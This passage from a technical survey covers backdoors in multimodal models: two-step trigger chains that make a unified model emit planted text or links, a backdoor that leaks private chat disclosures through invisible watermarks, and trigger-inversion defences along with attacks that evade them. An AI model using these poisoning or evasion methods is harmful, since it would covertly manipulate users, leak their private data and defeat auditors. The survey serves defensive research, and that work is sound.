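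The explanation fits the model-poisoned "proud" backdoor on Janus-Pro less well. The rater saw no rainbow in 53% of the pictures, yet the text appeared on 88.2% of triggered prompts in the joint test. The rated pictures came from a separately trained model with only the first link, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Either the pictures contain traces that people can't see, or the trigger word, which is still in the context, also affects the text directly.

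### Testing whether the picture carries the signal

Braun and colleagues tested the mechanism by changing what the model learns to associate with the planted text, though only for "proud" and the rainbow. In the complete attack, the model associates the text with the aligned picture, which is the one the trigger word produces. In one variant, it associates the text directly with the trigger word, without a picture in between. In another, it associates the text with arbitrary pictures, which breaks the chain from the rainbow to the text.

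| What the planted text is associated with | Poisoning | Liquid: joint | Liquid: no trigger | Janus-Pro: joint | Janus-Pro: no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | data | 14.8 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 0.0 |
| Arbitrary pictures | data | 36.2 | 11.0 | 58.8 | 13.3 |
| Aligned picture | data | 48.4 | 0.0 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| Trigger word | model | 9.8 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Arbitrary pictures | model | 10.2 | 4.0 | 42.1 | 20.9 |
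| Aligned picture | model | 57.8 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

With data poisoning, linking the word to the text through the aligned picture more than triples the joint rate on Liquid and roughly quadruples it on Janus-Pro, compared with linking them directly. Braun and colleagues say the direct link is weaker because the model learns in training to produce the text straight after the prompt, but in use it generates a whole picture first, which dilutes the word's effect.

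A backdoor that uses arbitrary pictures is fairly effective but easy to notice. On Janus-Pro with model poisoning, this variant was more effective than the complete attack (42.1% against 35.0%), but it also activated on 20.9% of prompts without the trigger. The aligned picture keeps the backdoor from activating on ordinary prompts.

These results are good evidence that the picture matters, but they don't show whether the word also acts on the text directly. A word too weak to produce the planted text by itself might still help produce it when the picture is faintly altered. Testing this would require keeping the trigger word in the prompt, replacing the generated picture with a clean one, and checking whether the planted text still appears, which neither variant does.

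Braun and colleagues did test the reverse, a picture without the trigger word. They gave models with the complete backdoor 300 pictures of the anarchy symbol, taken from the web and from another image generator. The models produced the planted text in 84% of cases. So the second link works alone, and it responds to the symbol itself, even in pictures the model didn't generate. A user who uploads a photograph of a wall with an anarchy symbol on it could activate the backdoor without typing "freedom".

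In effect, the model has a second, visual trigger. Braun and colleagues add that the chain could run the other way. An uploaded picture would trigger the planted text, and the web address in that text would then trigger another altered picture. They tested only the step from picture to text.

### The trigger word need not fit the target

"Cool" is obviously connected with smoking, and "tasty" with fast food. Such trigger words blend into ordinary prompts, but they might also work better because the model already connects them with the target. To test this, Braun and colleagues repeated the smoking attack on Liquid with five trigger words, ranging from closely related to unrelated.

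| Trigger word | Relation to smoking | Joint success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| tobacco | high | 66.8 |
| rebel | medium | 65.4 |
| cool | original choice | 65.1 |
| break | low | 62.6 |
| pillow | none | 66.2 |

"Pillow" worked as well as "tobacco" as a trigger, and the differences between the trigger words are no larger than chance would produce with 1,000 prompts per word. None of the five backdoors activated on prompts without its trigger. Even an auditor who has noticed the smoking scenes can't assume that the trigger is related to smoking.

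The trigger can also be a single character. In tests of the first link alone, replacing the Latin letter "o" with the identical-looking Greek omicron gave an average success rate of 57.8%, compared with 52.5% for common words. Omicron rarely appears in normal text, which probably makes it easier for a model to associate with something new. The joint tests used only common words, which Braun and colleagues regard as the harder and more realistic case.

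### Anole, where the links often fail to join

Braun and colleagues also tried the attack on Anole, a unified model built on Meta's Chameleon. With model poisoning, both effects occurred, but seldom together. "Proud" produced the rainbow in 16.2% of pictures and the planted text in 16.4% of replies. If the two were independent, they would occur together in $0.162 \times 0.164$, or about 2.7%, of prompts. The measured rate was 2.8%. For "cool" and smoking, it was 3.2%, compared with 2.7% expected by chance. The model had learned something from each half of the attack, but there is almost no sign that the picture led to the text.

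These were also poor backdoors in other ways. The smoking target appeared in 18.7% of pictures generated with the trigger, but also in 9.8% of those generated without it. Part of the reason is that Anole isn't good at drawing the targets. Even when a prompt explicitly asked for smoking, the unmodified model produced it only 14.8% of the time.

Data poisoning gave a different result on the same model. "Proud" produced the rainbow flag in 16.4% of pictures, and the planted text followed nearly every flag. The flag and text appeared together for 15.4% of prompts, compared with about 3.5% expected by chance. The anarchy symbol and planted text appeared together for only 0.8% of prompts, which is too low to show much either way.

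Braun and colleagues attribute the weak results to Anole's limited ability to draw the targets and to weak coupling between the two steps. The flag result suggests that weak coupling isn't a fixed property of Anole, since the two steps did work together there once the attacker planted the backdoor through the data. Coupling may depend on how the attacker plants the backdoor or on the particular text and pictures used, but one model with four scenarios is too little to tell. For auditors, the case is a warning that a model can contain both steps without the two working together.

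### Limits of the evidence

Few open models can generate both text and pictures in a single sequence of tokens, so the joint results come from only three. Braun and colleagues trained each poisoned model once and report no error bars. With 1,000 prompts, random variation in the outputs could shift a rate of 50% by about three percentage points either way. The variation between training runs is unknown, which matters most for the smaller differences in the tables. The experiments cover only fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. Braun and colleagues expect models to be at least as vulnerable to full fine-tuning or to poisoning during the original training, but they didn't test either.

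The planted texts are unusually easy to recognise because each contains an explicit keyword or link. This allows automatic scoring, but it would also let a simple output filter catch the attack. Braun and colleagues point out that a real attacker could choose a subtler target, such as a more favourable tone towards a brand or a gradual attempt to persuade. Defenders would then have no single string to search for, and the attack success rate would be harder to define.

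The joint tests also leave out hybrid models, which generate text token by token but produce pictures by diffusion. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Conversation*, later planted a link from text to picture in two such models, BAGEL and OmniGen2. If a user mentions something private in a chat, such as a pregnancy, the altered model adds an invisible watermark to a later, unrelated picture. Anyone with the picture and the attacker's decoder can then learn what the user disclosed.

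Across 13 kinds of disclosure, the decoder detected an average of 70% of cases while wrongly flagging 1% of pictures from other chats. The team tested the backdoors on phrasings not used in training, so the trigger was closer to a meaning than to a fixed string of words. The experiments don't test whether a picture made by diffusion can then change the model's text, so nobody has yet shown the complete two-step backdoor in a hybrid model.

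Braun and colleagues name trigger inversion as one of several existing methods that could be a starting point for defending unified models. They tested prompt scanners and a change to the training themselves, but leave open whether methods for screening a finished model extend to this setting.

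## Trigger inversion in diffusion models

Auditors first tried trigger inversion on diffusion models that generate pictures without a prompt. These models' only input is the starting noise, so the attacker puts the trigger there. For example, a backdoored model might generate the attacker's picture of a pink hat when the noise has a white square added in one corner, and ordinary pictures otherwise. An, Chou and colleagues (2023) introduced *Elijah*, which they describe as the first method for detecting and removing such backdoors.

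Activating this backdoor requires altering the noise, which someone typing a prompt into an ordinary service cannot do. Inpainting, where a model fills in the missing part of a picture, lets an outsider activate the backdoor, because the user supplies the damaged picture and can put the trigger in it.

### How a trigger shifts the noise

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. To generate one, the model starts from noise $\epsilon$, in which each number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker adds a fixed pattern $r$ to get $\epsilon + r$. The noise still differs every time, but its mean is now $r$. An and colleagues call this a *distribution shift*.

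At each denoising step, the network estimates how much noise the current picture contains, and a procedure called the sampler uses that estimate to remove some of it. The attacker trains the network to turn ordinary noise into ordinary pictures and shifted noise into the target. For this to work, the network must preserve some of the shift from one step to the next.

An and colleagues studied three attacks, all of which require the attacker to control training. BadDiffusion works on one standard type of diffusion model, and VillanDiffusion extends the idea to other types and to faster samplers. TrojDiff can blend a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, into the noise, and its target can be a class of pictures, such as horses, instead of a single picture. But to activate TrojDiff's backdoor, the attacker has to switch to a modified sampler as well as alter the noise.

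### Searching for the shift instead of the target

The auditor doesn't know the backdoor's target image, such as a pink hat, so the search can't use it in place of a classifier's label. An and colleagues instead search for a trigger pattern that, when added to the input, causes a shift that the network preserves in its output.

Let $M(x_t,t)$ be the network's output for the noisy picture $x_t$ at step $t$, and let $\tau$ be a candidate trigger. They assume that the shift at each step is a multiple of the trigger:

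$$\mathbb{E}[M(x_t + \lambda_t \tau, t)] - \mathbb{E}[M(x_t, t)] = \lambda_{t-1}\tau.$$

The left side is the change in the network's average output when the auditor adds the pattern, and the right side is the same pattern at a different strength. Checking this at every step would be slow, because the auditor would have to generate the intermediate pictures first. An and colleagues check only the first denoising step, $T$. The input there is pure noise, whose distribution the auditor knows exactly, and the network's ordinary estimates average to zero. The loss becomes

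$$L(\tau) = \big\| \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M(\epsilon + \tau, T)] - \lambda\tau \big\|.$$

The search starts from a random pattern $\tau$. The auditor adds it to a batch of noise samples, runs the network once on each, averages the outputs and compares the average with $\lambda\tau$. The auditor then uses the gradient to adjust the pattern and repeats the process up to 100 times. An and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 after trying values from 0 to 1 on some of their models. The search needs no clean pictures, and it runs once per model instead of once per label.

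An all-zero pattern also satisfies this loss, so a low loss doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. The auditor therefore generates 16 pictures from noise with the recovered pattern and measures two features. One is the *uniformity score*, the average distance between pairs of pictures:

$$S = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \| x_i - x_j \|.$$

Despite its name, the score is low when the pictures are alike, and close to zero if all 16 show the same pink hat. The other feature is *total variation*, which measures how noisy a picture is by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It helps because a recovered pattern usually makes a model without a backdoor generate poor, noisy pictures, while an attacker's target image normally has little noise. Low values of both features suggest a backdoor.

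To decide from these features whether a model is backdoored, An and colleagues either train a small classifier on clean models and models backdoored with a different attack from the one being tested, or set a threshold using clean models alone. They tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering the three attacks and 13 samplers. The trained classifier was at least 98% accurate for every combination of attack and model. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms on the clean training models, accuracy was 92% to 100% for the uniformity score and 96% to 100% for total variation.

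These are overall accuracies, so they don't show the false-alarm rate separately. The tests also used only a fifth of the clean models, or about 30 at most. Even with no false alarms among 30 models, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

As with classifiers, a diffusion model may have other triggers besides the one recovered. In one experiment, An and colleagues disabled the attacker's trigger with 20 updates to the model, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. Adding ordinary training on clean pictures to the repair solved this problem, and pictures generated by the suspect model worked about as well as real ones.

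### Searching for a loss of variety

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) examines the finished pictures instead of the network's first estimate. A model normally turns different noise samples into different pictures, but a trigger makes the pictures alike, so the method searches for a pattern that reduces their variety.

In each round, the auditor generates a batch of pictures with the candidate pattern. An image encoder, CLIP, converts each picture into a list of numbers $z_i$, with similar lists for similar pictures. The loss is

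$$\ell_s = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \cos(z_i, z_j),$$

where the cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. If all the pictures are identical, the loss is zero.

Clean diffusion models also have patterns that make their pictures alike, much like the natural triggers of image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues found that these patterns typically produce random noise or a single flat colour, and they use this to filter them out. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are, is very high for noise and very low for a flat colour. A second loss penalises any picture whose entropy $H_i$ is outside a wide range:

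$$\ell_e = \sum_i \big[\max(H_i - 8.5,\, 0) + \max(0.1 - H_i,\, 0)\big].$$

The search minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Without the entropy term, accuracy fell from 100% to 65% on BadDiffusion, from 97% to 51% on VillanDiffusion and from 100% to 75% on TrojDiff. Much of the method's accuracy therefore depends on the attacker's target looking like a picture when natural targets do not.

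Jiang and colleagues call the search "black-box", although their auditor has the weights. The name presumably refers to how they calculate the gradient, using the equation that relates the starting noise to the picture and the trigger. The auditor still must run the sampler for 50 to 1,000 denoising steps in every round. The search took two to nine minutes per model on small pictures.

The auditor flags a model if at least half of the generated pictures belong to one group of near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This rule needs no training models. But the search checks the rule in every round and stops as soon as a pattern meets it, so a clean model has up to 100 chances to be wrongly flagged.

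### Cancelling the unknown shift

The value $\lambda = 0.5$ in Elijah is a guess about the attack. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, point out that the trigger affects the network's estimates differently in each attack. In TrojDiff it adds no offset to the estimates the network learns to make, and in VillanDiffusion the offset depends on a function that only the attacker knows. They write a triggered picture at step $t$ as

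$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon + c_t r,$$

where $x_0$ is the target, $\epsilon$ the noise and $r$ the trigger. The auditor knows $a_t$ and $b_t$ from the ordinary diffusion process but not $c_t$, which rises from 0 for the finished picture to 1 for the starting noise. In a common type of diffusion model, the attacker trains the network $F$ so that its error in estimating the noise is

$$F(x_t,t) - \epsilon = -d_t\, r.$$

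The auditor doesn't know $d_t$ either, but it is the same for every noise sample. Mo and colleagues therefore use two samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and subtract one error from the other:

$$L(r) = \Big\| \big[F(x_t^{(1)},t) - \epsilon_1\big] - \big[F(x_t^{(2)},t) - \epsilon_2\big] \Big\| - \mu \|r\|.$$

If the trigger causes an error of −0.3 at some pixel in both samples, the difference is zero, so the auditor doesn't need to know the error's value. The last term, with weight $\mu$, favors larger patterns to keep the search from returning an all-zero one.

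The loss still contains the unknown target $x_0$, so Mo and colleagues find the trigger pattern in two stages. They first search near the beginning of denoising, where the image is almost pure noise and the target hardly matters, so random noise can stand in for it. They then run a fast ten-step sampler on the recovered pattern to get a rough version of the target, put that into the loss and refine the pattern. With the first stage alone, the method correctly recognised only a third of the clean models, and with the second alone it missed 22% of the backdoored ones.

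The auditor judges the model from the pattern rather than from generated pictures. For each pixel value, the auditor uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the noise distributions with and without the pattern are. If the trigger changes only the average of the noise, the divergence at pixel value $i$ is $r_i^2/2$. A high mean or a high variance of these divergences across the picture is suspicious.

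The mean and variance of the divergence catch different kinds of trigger. A pattern that adds 0.5 to every value gives a divergence of 0.125 everywhere, so the mean is 0.125 and the variance is zero. A patch that shifts only 5% of the values, each by 2, gives a lower mean of 0.1 but a higher variance of 0.19. On a clean model, the search ends close to an all-zero pattern, and both statistics are small. A large recovered trigger is therefore a warning sign in a diffusion model, whereas in an image classifier the warning sign is an unusually small trigger.

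PureDiffusion, another inversion method, searches for a trigger pattern that fits at many denoising steps. An and colleagues gave up this kind of check to save time. A pattern that must fit at many steps should be harder to find by accident than one that must fit only at the first, but each round of the search takes more computation.

### How the methods compare

Mo and colleagues tested TERD on small images with 100 clean models and 120 backdoored ones, 20 for each of six settings. It detected every backdoored model from the three attacks, with no false alarms. They also ran Elijah in the same test, once with a classifier trained on example models and once with thresholds set using only clean models. The table gives Elijah's results in per cent.

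| Attack | Trained classifier: backdoors caught | Trained classifier: false alarms | Clean-only thresholds: backdoors caught | Clean-only thresholds: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 51.7 | 0 | 21.6 | 32 |
| TrojDiff | 100 | 100 | 47.5 | 40 |
| VillanDiffusion | 62.3 | 97 | 58.3 | 50 |

On TrojDiff, the trained classifier flagged every model, clean or not, so its 100% detection rate does not show that it can identify backdoored models. These results are far worse than those An and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because the training examples differed. Mo and colleagues trained TERD's classifier on five clean models and 50 models with a single BadDiffusion trigger and target, and they appear to have given Elijah the same examples. An and colleagues used a more varied training set.

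Jiang and colleagues also compared Elijah with their own method on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Their table gives each method's accuracy in classifying models as clean or backdoored, and how often the recovered trigger produced the attacker's target, both as percentages.

| Attack and model | Elijah: accuracy | Elijah: trigger works | Diff-Cleanse: accuracy | Diff-Cleanse: trigger works |
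|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, small pictures | 100 | 56 | 100 | 90 |
| BadDiffusion, faces | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, small pictures | 62 | 9 | 97 | 83 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, faces | 100 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model | 100 | 12 | 100 | 88 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion model | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| TrojDiff, single picture as target | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

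Elijah performed poorly against VillanDiffusion in both re-runs. On the other attacks, Jiang and colleagues found perfect accuracy, while Mo and colleagues found many errors. Both teams were testing Elijah as a rival to their own method, and both had to choose how to train its classifier. Most likely, Elijah's two features do carry information about backdoors, but the boundary between clean and backdoored models shifts from one collection of models to another, so an auditor with a single unfamiliar checkpoint wouldn't know where to draw it.

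Elijah also reached some correct verdicts even though the triggers it recovered didn't work. On the VillanDiffusion face models with fast samplers, its accuracy was 100%, but its recovered triggers never produced the target. Jiang and colleagues argue that such a verdict is hard to trust, because the auditor has no picture of the attacker's target to show as evidence.

Neither test compared TERD with Diff-Cleanse, so their near-perfect scores don't show which is better. TERD also scored 100% on larger images of faces, using the classifier and thresholds from the small images. All these tests used the same three published attacks, which each method's developers had studied beforehand.

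### Several targets and faint triggers

Elijah's detection method depends on the triggered pictures being alike. Mo and colleagues object that TrojDiff can have many target pictures with varied colours and patterns. The uniformity score measures differences between pixels, and if the target is "a horse", the pictures may differ at almost every pixel even though they share a subject.

Diff-Cleanse compares pictures through CLIP, which responds more to what a picture shows. Jiang and colleagues tested it on TrojDiff models with a class of pictures as the target. The class was either in the model's own training data, such as horses, or foreign to it, such as handwritten sevens. Diff-Cleanse's accuracy was 100% for both, although the recovered triggers produced the right class only 71% and 73% of the time, respectively. The models' triggers included both patches and patterns blended into the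 whole picture, so the search isn't limited to compact shapes.

Jiang and colleagues write that they used a similarity cut-off of 0.9 in all experiments, but their description of the algorithm gives 0.75 for targets that are a class. An auditor doesn't know which kind of target the attacker chose, so can't tell which cut-off to use. Applying 0.75 to every model might catch both kinds, but it could also flag more clean models, and the overall accuracy doesn't show how many.

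An attacker can also try to make the trigger harder to reconstruct. An and colleagues tried two attacks to evade Elijah. In one, they trained the model to suppress the shift at the first denoising step, and in the other, they introduced the shift only from the second step on. The backdoor stopped working in both cases, which suggested that an attacker could not avoid the shift that the search looks for.

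Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *UIBDiffusion*, kept the shift but used a trigger of unstructured noise, spread over the whole picture and too weak for people to notice. They planted it at seven poisoning rates, from 5% to 90%, and report that Elijah detected none of the backdoors. The attack still worked every time after Elijah's attempted repair. When they added the trigger Elijah recovered to ordinary noise, it didn't activate the backdoor.

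The evidence that Elijah couldn't reconstruct the trigger is stronger than the evidence that it couldn't detect the backdoor. According to an appendix to the same paper, Elijah detected the faint trigger but failed to reconstruct it, which contradicts the main results. The seven models also used the same kind of target and the same dataset of small images.

Han and colleagues used TERD for input-level detection, sorting noise samples into triggered and ordinary ones, and it recognised none of the triggered samples. They didn't report whether TERD would still flag the model itself as backdoored. It may well fail there too, since both tests use the same recovered pattern, but a wrong pattern can still be large enough for TERD to flag the model.

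Mo and colleagues had already tested TERD on weak triggers. When they reduced TrojDiff's triggers to a tenth of their strength, TERD's detection rate fell, but so did the quality of the model's ordinary pictures, which would alert a user. Han and colleagues report that their faint trigger avoids this trade-off. With 5% poisoning, the trigger worked every time, and the ordinary pictures were about as good as a clean model's.

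A search suited to faint triggers might do better than Elijah and TERD. Han and colleagues attribute the two methods' failures to their loss functions, which approximate small, unstructured noise poorly. They didn't test Diff-Cleanse, which can use any pattern that makes the generated images alike, even if it isn't the attacker's. A model with one hidden trigger often responds to other patterns too, but it isn't known whether Diff-Cleanse would find one in these models.

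### Why a word is harder to search for than noise

Noise suits this kind of search unusually well. Each of the 3,072 numbers can change by any amount and the input is still valid, so the auditor can start with a poor pattern and improve it in small steps. The auditor also knows the exact distribution of clean inputs, and can generate as many as needed and measure a shift from their average of zero.

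A word in a prompt has none of these advantages. No valid input lies halfway between "cool" and "tasty". A search can move through the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but it may end at a point that corresponds to no word. An auditor can try each of the 256,000 text entries in Liquid's vocabulary, but there are about 65 billion pairs. A word also can't serve as a fixed pattern that the auditor adds to every prompt, because its effect depends on the words around it.

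Triggers are also hard to distinguish from ordinary words in text-to-image models. An input that makes every picture show a horse is suspicious in a model without prompts, but the word "horse" is supposed to do that in a text-to-image model. Prompts normally shift the output and reduce its variety, so neither effect is by itself a sign of a backdoor.

The noise-based methods mostly don't address text triggers. Mo et al. and Jiang et al. both argue that defenders can handle these by cleaning or checking the text encoder, the separate network that turns a prompt into numbers for the diffusion model. Neither approach applies to Liquid, which has no starting noise to search and no separate text encoder to clean or check.

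### Which assumptions remain

The search in image classifiers relied on six assumptions. The noise-based methods treat them as follows.

| Assumption for classifiers | Noise-based methods |
|---|---|
| There is a finite list of outputs to try | Removed: a preserved shift or a loss of variety replaces the label |
| Each trigger leads to one fixed output | Relaxed: Elijah expects near-identical pictures, Diff-Cleanse similar ones, and TERD a consistent error in the network's estimates |
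| The trigger is in the input being searched | Kept: the trigger must be in the noise |
| A usable gradient leads to the trigger | Kept, and faint triggers seem to exploit it |
| The trigger is small or simple | Partly removed: there is no size penalty, but the pattern must be the same for every noise sample |
| Clean models have no equally good triggers | Kept with filters: Diff-Cleanse excludes noise and flat colours, and TERD expects clean models to yield almost no pattern |

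The main advance is removing the list of outputs, because a two-step backdoor has no such list either. But Elijah and Diff-Cleanse replace the label with similarity among the triggered pictures, which fits the smoking example poorly. The prompts "a cool street" and "a cool kitchen" produce a street and a kitchen, each with a cigarette somewhere in the picture. The two whole pictures may be no more alike than a clean model's street and kitchen. If the auditor generates many pictures from the same prompt, they will resemble one another with or without the backdoor.

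TERD can reach a verdict even when the images differ, but only if a fixed pattern in the noise causes the same error every time. A trigger word in an autoregressive model acts through a long series of random token draws, and there is no known reason to expect these to produce a constant offset that an auditor could cancel by subtracting two samples.

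## Searching for triggers across text and images

A diffusion model that works without prompts has only the noise to search. When a model takes both a picture and a sentence, an attacker can split the trigger between them. A model for visual question answering, for example, receives a picture and a question and chooses an answer from a fixed list. Suppose the picture shows a teddy bear and the question is "What is it?" A backdoored model answers normally if only the picture contains the attacker's patch or only the question contains the attacker's word, but it answers "killer robot" if both are present. In *TIJO* (2023), Sur, Sikka and colleagues presented what they believe is the first method for auditing a finished model for these *dual-key* backdoors.

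### Why the two searches have to run together

Searching for a trigger word with clean pictures, and then for a patch with clean questions, fails against a well-made dual-key backdoor, because neither half of the trigger affects the answer on its own. Even trying the right word may produce no improvement, since none of the pictures contains the patch. Sur and colleagues therefore optimise both parts at once.

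For the text, they borrow a method from language models. Each token has an embedding $e$, and the gradient of the loss $\ell$ shows how the loss would change if the trigger token's embedding moved slightly. For every token $i$ in the vocabulary, the auditor estimates the effect of putting it in place of the current trigger token $t$ as

$$(e_i - e_t)^\top \nabla_{e_t}\ell,$$

switches to a token with a low value, and repeats.

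Optimising a patch of pixels to find the image trigger, as one would for an image classifier, doesn't work well here because these question-answering models don't take pixels as input. A separate object detector first selects 36 boxes in the picture and turns each into a list of features, which the model combines with the question. The detector may not draw a box around a trial patch, in which case the patch has no effect on the answer. Sur and colleagues tried forcing a box around the patch, but this also failed because the detector keeps little information about a random patch, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

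They solve the problem by skipping the pixels and adding a pattern $r$ directly to the detector's features. With $D$ for the detector, $f$ for the model, $q$ for the question, $x$ for the picture and $\tilde y$ for a candidate answer, the search is

$$\min_{t,\,r}\; \mathbb{E}_{q,x}\Big[\ell\big(\tilde y,\; f(q \oplus t,\; D(x) + r)\big)\Big],$$

where $q \oplus t$ is the question with the trigger token added. The auditor runs up to 15 steps for each answer on the list and keeps the answer with the lowest loss. It helps to add the pattern to all 36 boxes. When Sur and colleagues added it only to the box that most clearly contained an object, the AUC on dual-key models fell from 0.92 to 0.72.

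The method was tested on TrojVQA, a collection of more than 800 models covering ten architectures and four detectors. The table gives the AUC for separating backdoored models from clean ones.

| Planted trigger | Text-only search | Image-only search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Solid patch | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and solid patch | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
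| Word and optimised patch | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Word and either patch | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Searching only the text or only the images is nearly perfect when the trigger is in that input. On dual-key models, the text search is no better than guessing, and the image search does somewhat better, mostly on a few architectures. Sur and colleagues suspect these architectures are poorly suited to two-part triggers. The joint search works in every case tested, so an auditor doesn't need to know in advance which input contains the trigger.

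Because the joint search can adjust both a word and a pattern on every box, it can often change a clean model's answers too. When Sur and colleagues judged models by how often the recovered trigger worked, the AUC on dual-key models was only 0.53. They judge by the lowest loss instead, but some clean models also reached a loss close to zero, particularly in three of the ten architectures. The triggers found in these clean models are natural triggers, like those in image classifiers.

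The auditor can also make the recovered features visible by optimising a 64-by-64-pixel patch until the detector produces similar features. For triggers that the attacker had optimised, the result resembled the real patch. The method needs a finite list of answers, as well as labelled models to train its final classifier. It also assumes that the attacker did not modify the detector. Sur and colleagues did not study attacks designed to evade the method, leaving them for later work.

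### Guessing the target in an image-text encoder

CLIP consists of an image encoder $E_I$ and a text encoder $E_T$, trained so that a picture and its caption are close together in a shared space. It has no built-in list of classes, so to classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a mushroom", and picks the one closest to the picture. Developers also build the encoders into other systems, including image generators, so a backdoor in one encoder can affect many systems.

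The attacks that Sun and colleagues address with InverTune plant an image trigger in the image encoder. They identify the target before searching for the trigger. The auditor computes one small perturbation that makes the model misclassify pictures in general, without aiming at any class, and compares the predictions before and after:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{y}\,\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big).$$

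General attacks on a model backdoored to classify triggered pictures as "mushroom" raised the share of pictures labelled "mushroom" by about 97%. The next largest rise was 2%, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. A backdoor seems to create a weakness near the target's caption that general attacks end up exploiting, even though the image encoder represents the perturbed pictures differently from triggered ones.

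The method avoids running a full search for every label, but the auditor still has to list the classes to compare. Sun and colleagues used the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which include all the targets they planted ("mushroom", "banana", "lemon" and "ski"). If the attacker's target were a brand missing from the list, the test could at best point to something similar.

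The second stage is a mask-and-pattern search with a loss suited to CLIP. Let $\tilde x$ be a picture $x$ with the candidate trigger applied. The main term pulls the picture towards the target's caption and away from the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(E_I(\tilde x), E_T(y_t))/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(E_I(\tilde x), E_T(y_i))/\tau\big)}.$$

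Here $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the captions. A second term penalises the distance between $E_I(\tilde x)$ and $E_I(x)$, so that the picture's embedding moves no further than necessary. Sun and colleagues had found that pictures with a real trigger form a cluster separate from pictures of real mushrooms, so a recovered trigger that painted a mushroom would be wrong. The other two terms penalise visible changes to the picture and the size of the mask.

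The recovered triggers worked 76% to 91% of the time across six attacks, compared with 80% to 98% for the planted ones. Sun and colleagues also used a recovered trigger to repair the model by retraining the neurons that responded to it. This reduced the success rate of BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, from 98.36% to 0.49%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. When they guided the retraining with the general perturbation from the first stage instead, BadCLIP still worked 54% of the time, so searching for the trigger did improve the repair.

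These experiments mostly measure repair on models known to have a backdoor. They don't show how often the first stage would identify a target in a clean model, which an auditor would need to know when examining an unfamiliar checkpoint.

### Recovering a text trigger without a target

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, search the text encoder for triggers without needing a list of targets. In the attacks they consider, adding a trigger such as "zzzz" to any prompt makes the encoder treat the prompt as if it said "cat". An image generator that uses the encoder will then draw a cat, whatever else the prompt says.

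Their method, AMDET, relies on a side effect of such triggers. The encoder builds each token's representation from the tokens that token attends to. Most of the attention goes to the marker at the start of the prompt in a clean encoder, but to the trigger in a backdoored one. Every token then takes on the trigger's meaning, and the representations become alike, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. Wang and colleagues call this *feature assimilation*.

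The auditor doesn't look for the trigger word itself, because there are too many possible words and phrases to try. Instead, the auditor inserts one freely adjustable vector $v$ after the start marker and optimises that. The vector need not correspond to any word, so the search can follow a gradient just as a search over noise can. For a prompt $P$, let $\hat P$ be the same prompt with $v$ inserted. The loss, summed over many prompts, is

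$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(f(\hat P)_i, f(\hat P)_j\big) + \lambda\cos\big(f(P), f(\hat P)\big) + \gamma\cos\big(f(\hat P), f_{\text{anchor}}(\hat P)\big).$$

The first term rewards similar token representations. The second rewards a vector that changes the meaning of the prompt. The third rewards a vector that affects the suspect model differently than it affects an *anchor*. The anchor is an earlier or official version of the encoder that the auditor assumes is clean.

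Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored encoders, with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens, and 1,800 they had fine-tuned on clean data. The target was either text or an image. The last column gives the cosine similarity, as a percentage, between the encoder's output for the recovered vector and its output for the real trigger.

| Encoder and target | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Match with real target |
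|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 87.3 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 86.0 |
| CLIP, picture | 87.7 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 88.4 |
| LongCLIP, text | 88.3 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| LongCLIP, picture | 87.9 | 94.7 | 91.1 | 83.1 |
| SigLIP, text | 100 | 79.7 | 88.7 | 50.6 |
| SigLIP, picture | 100 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 49.4 |

Recall is the share of backdoored models that the method flags, precision is the share of flagged models that have a backdoor, and F1 combines the two. One audit takes about five and a half minutes on a consumer graphics card. When Wang and colleagues loaded the recovered vector into the image generator Stable Diffusion, the pictures had the same content as those produced by the real trigger. The auditor therefore learns the target without knowing the trigger word, which makes AMDET partly a form of target inversion.

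AMDET's F1 of 89% overstates how well it would work in practice, because half of the models in the test had backdoors. If the clean models were spread evenly over the six settings, AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP encoders. If only one downloaded encoder in a hundred had a backdoor, then out of 10,000 encoders, AMDET would flag about 92 of the 100 with backdoors and about 1,300 of the 9,900 without, so only about 7% of its alarms would be right. In the tests that Wang and colleagues used to compare settings, precision was 76%, lower than in the test above.

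The method also needs the anchor, and found none of the backdoored models without it. The official CLIP release can serve as the anchor for a fine-tuned copy, but someone who downloads a model has nothing to compare it with if no related model is trusted.

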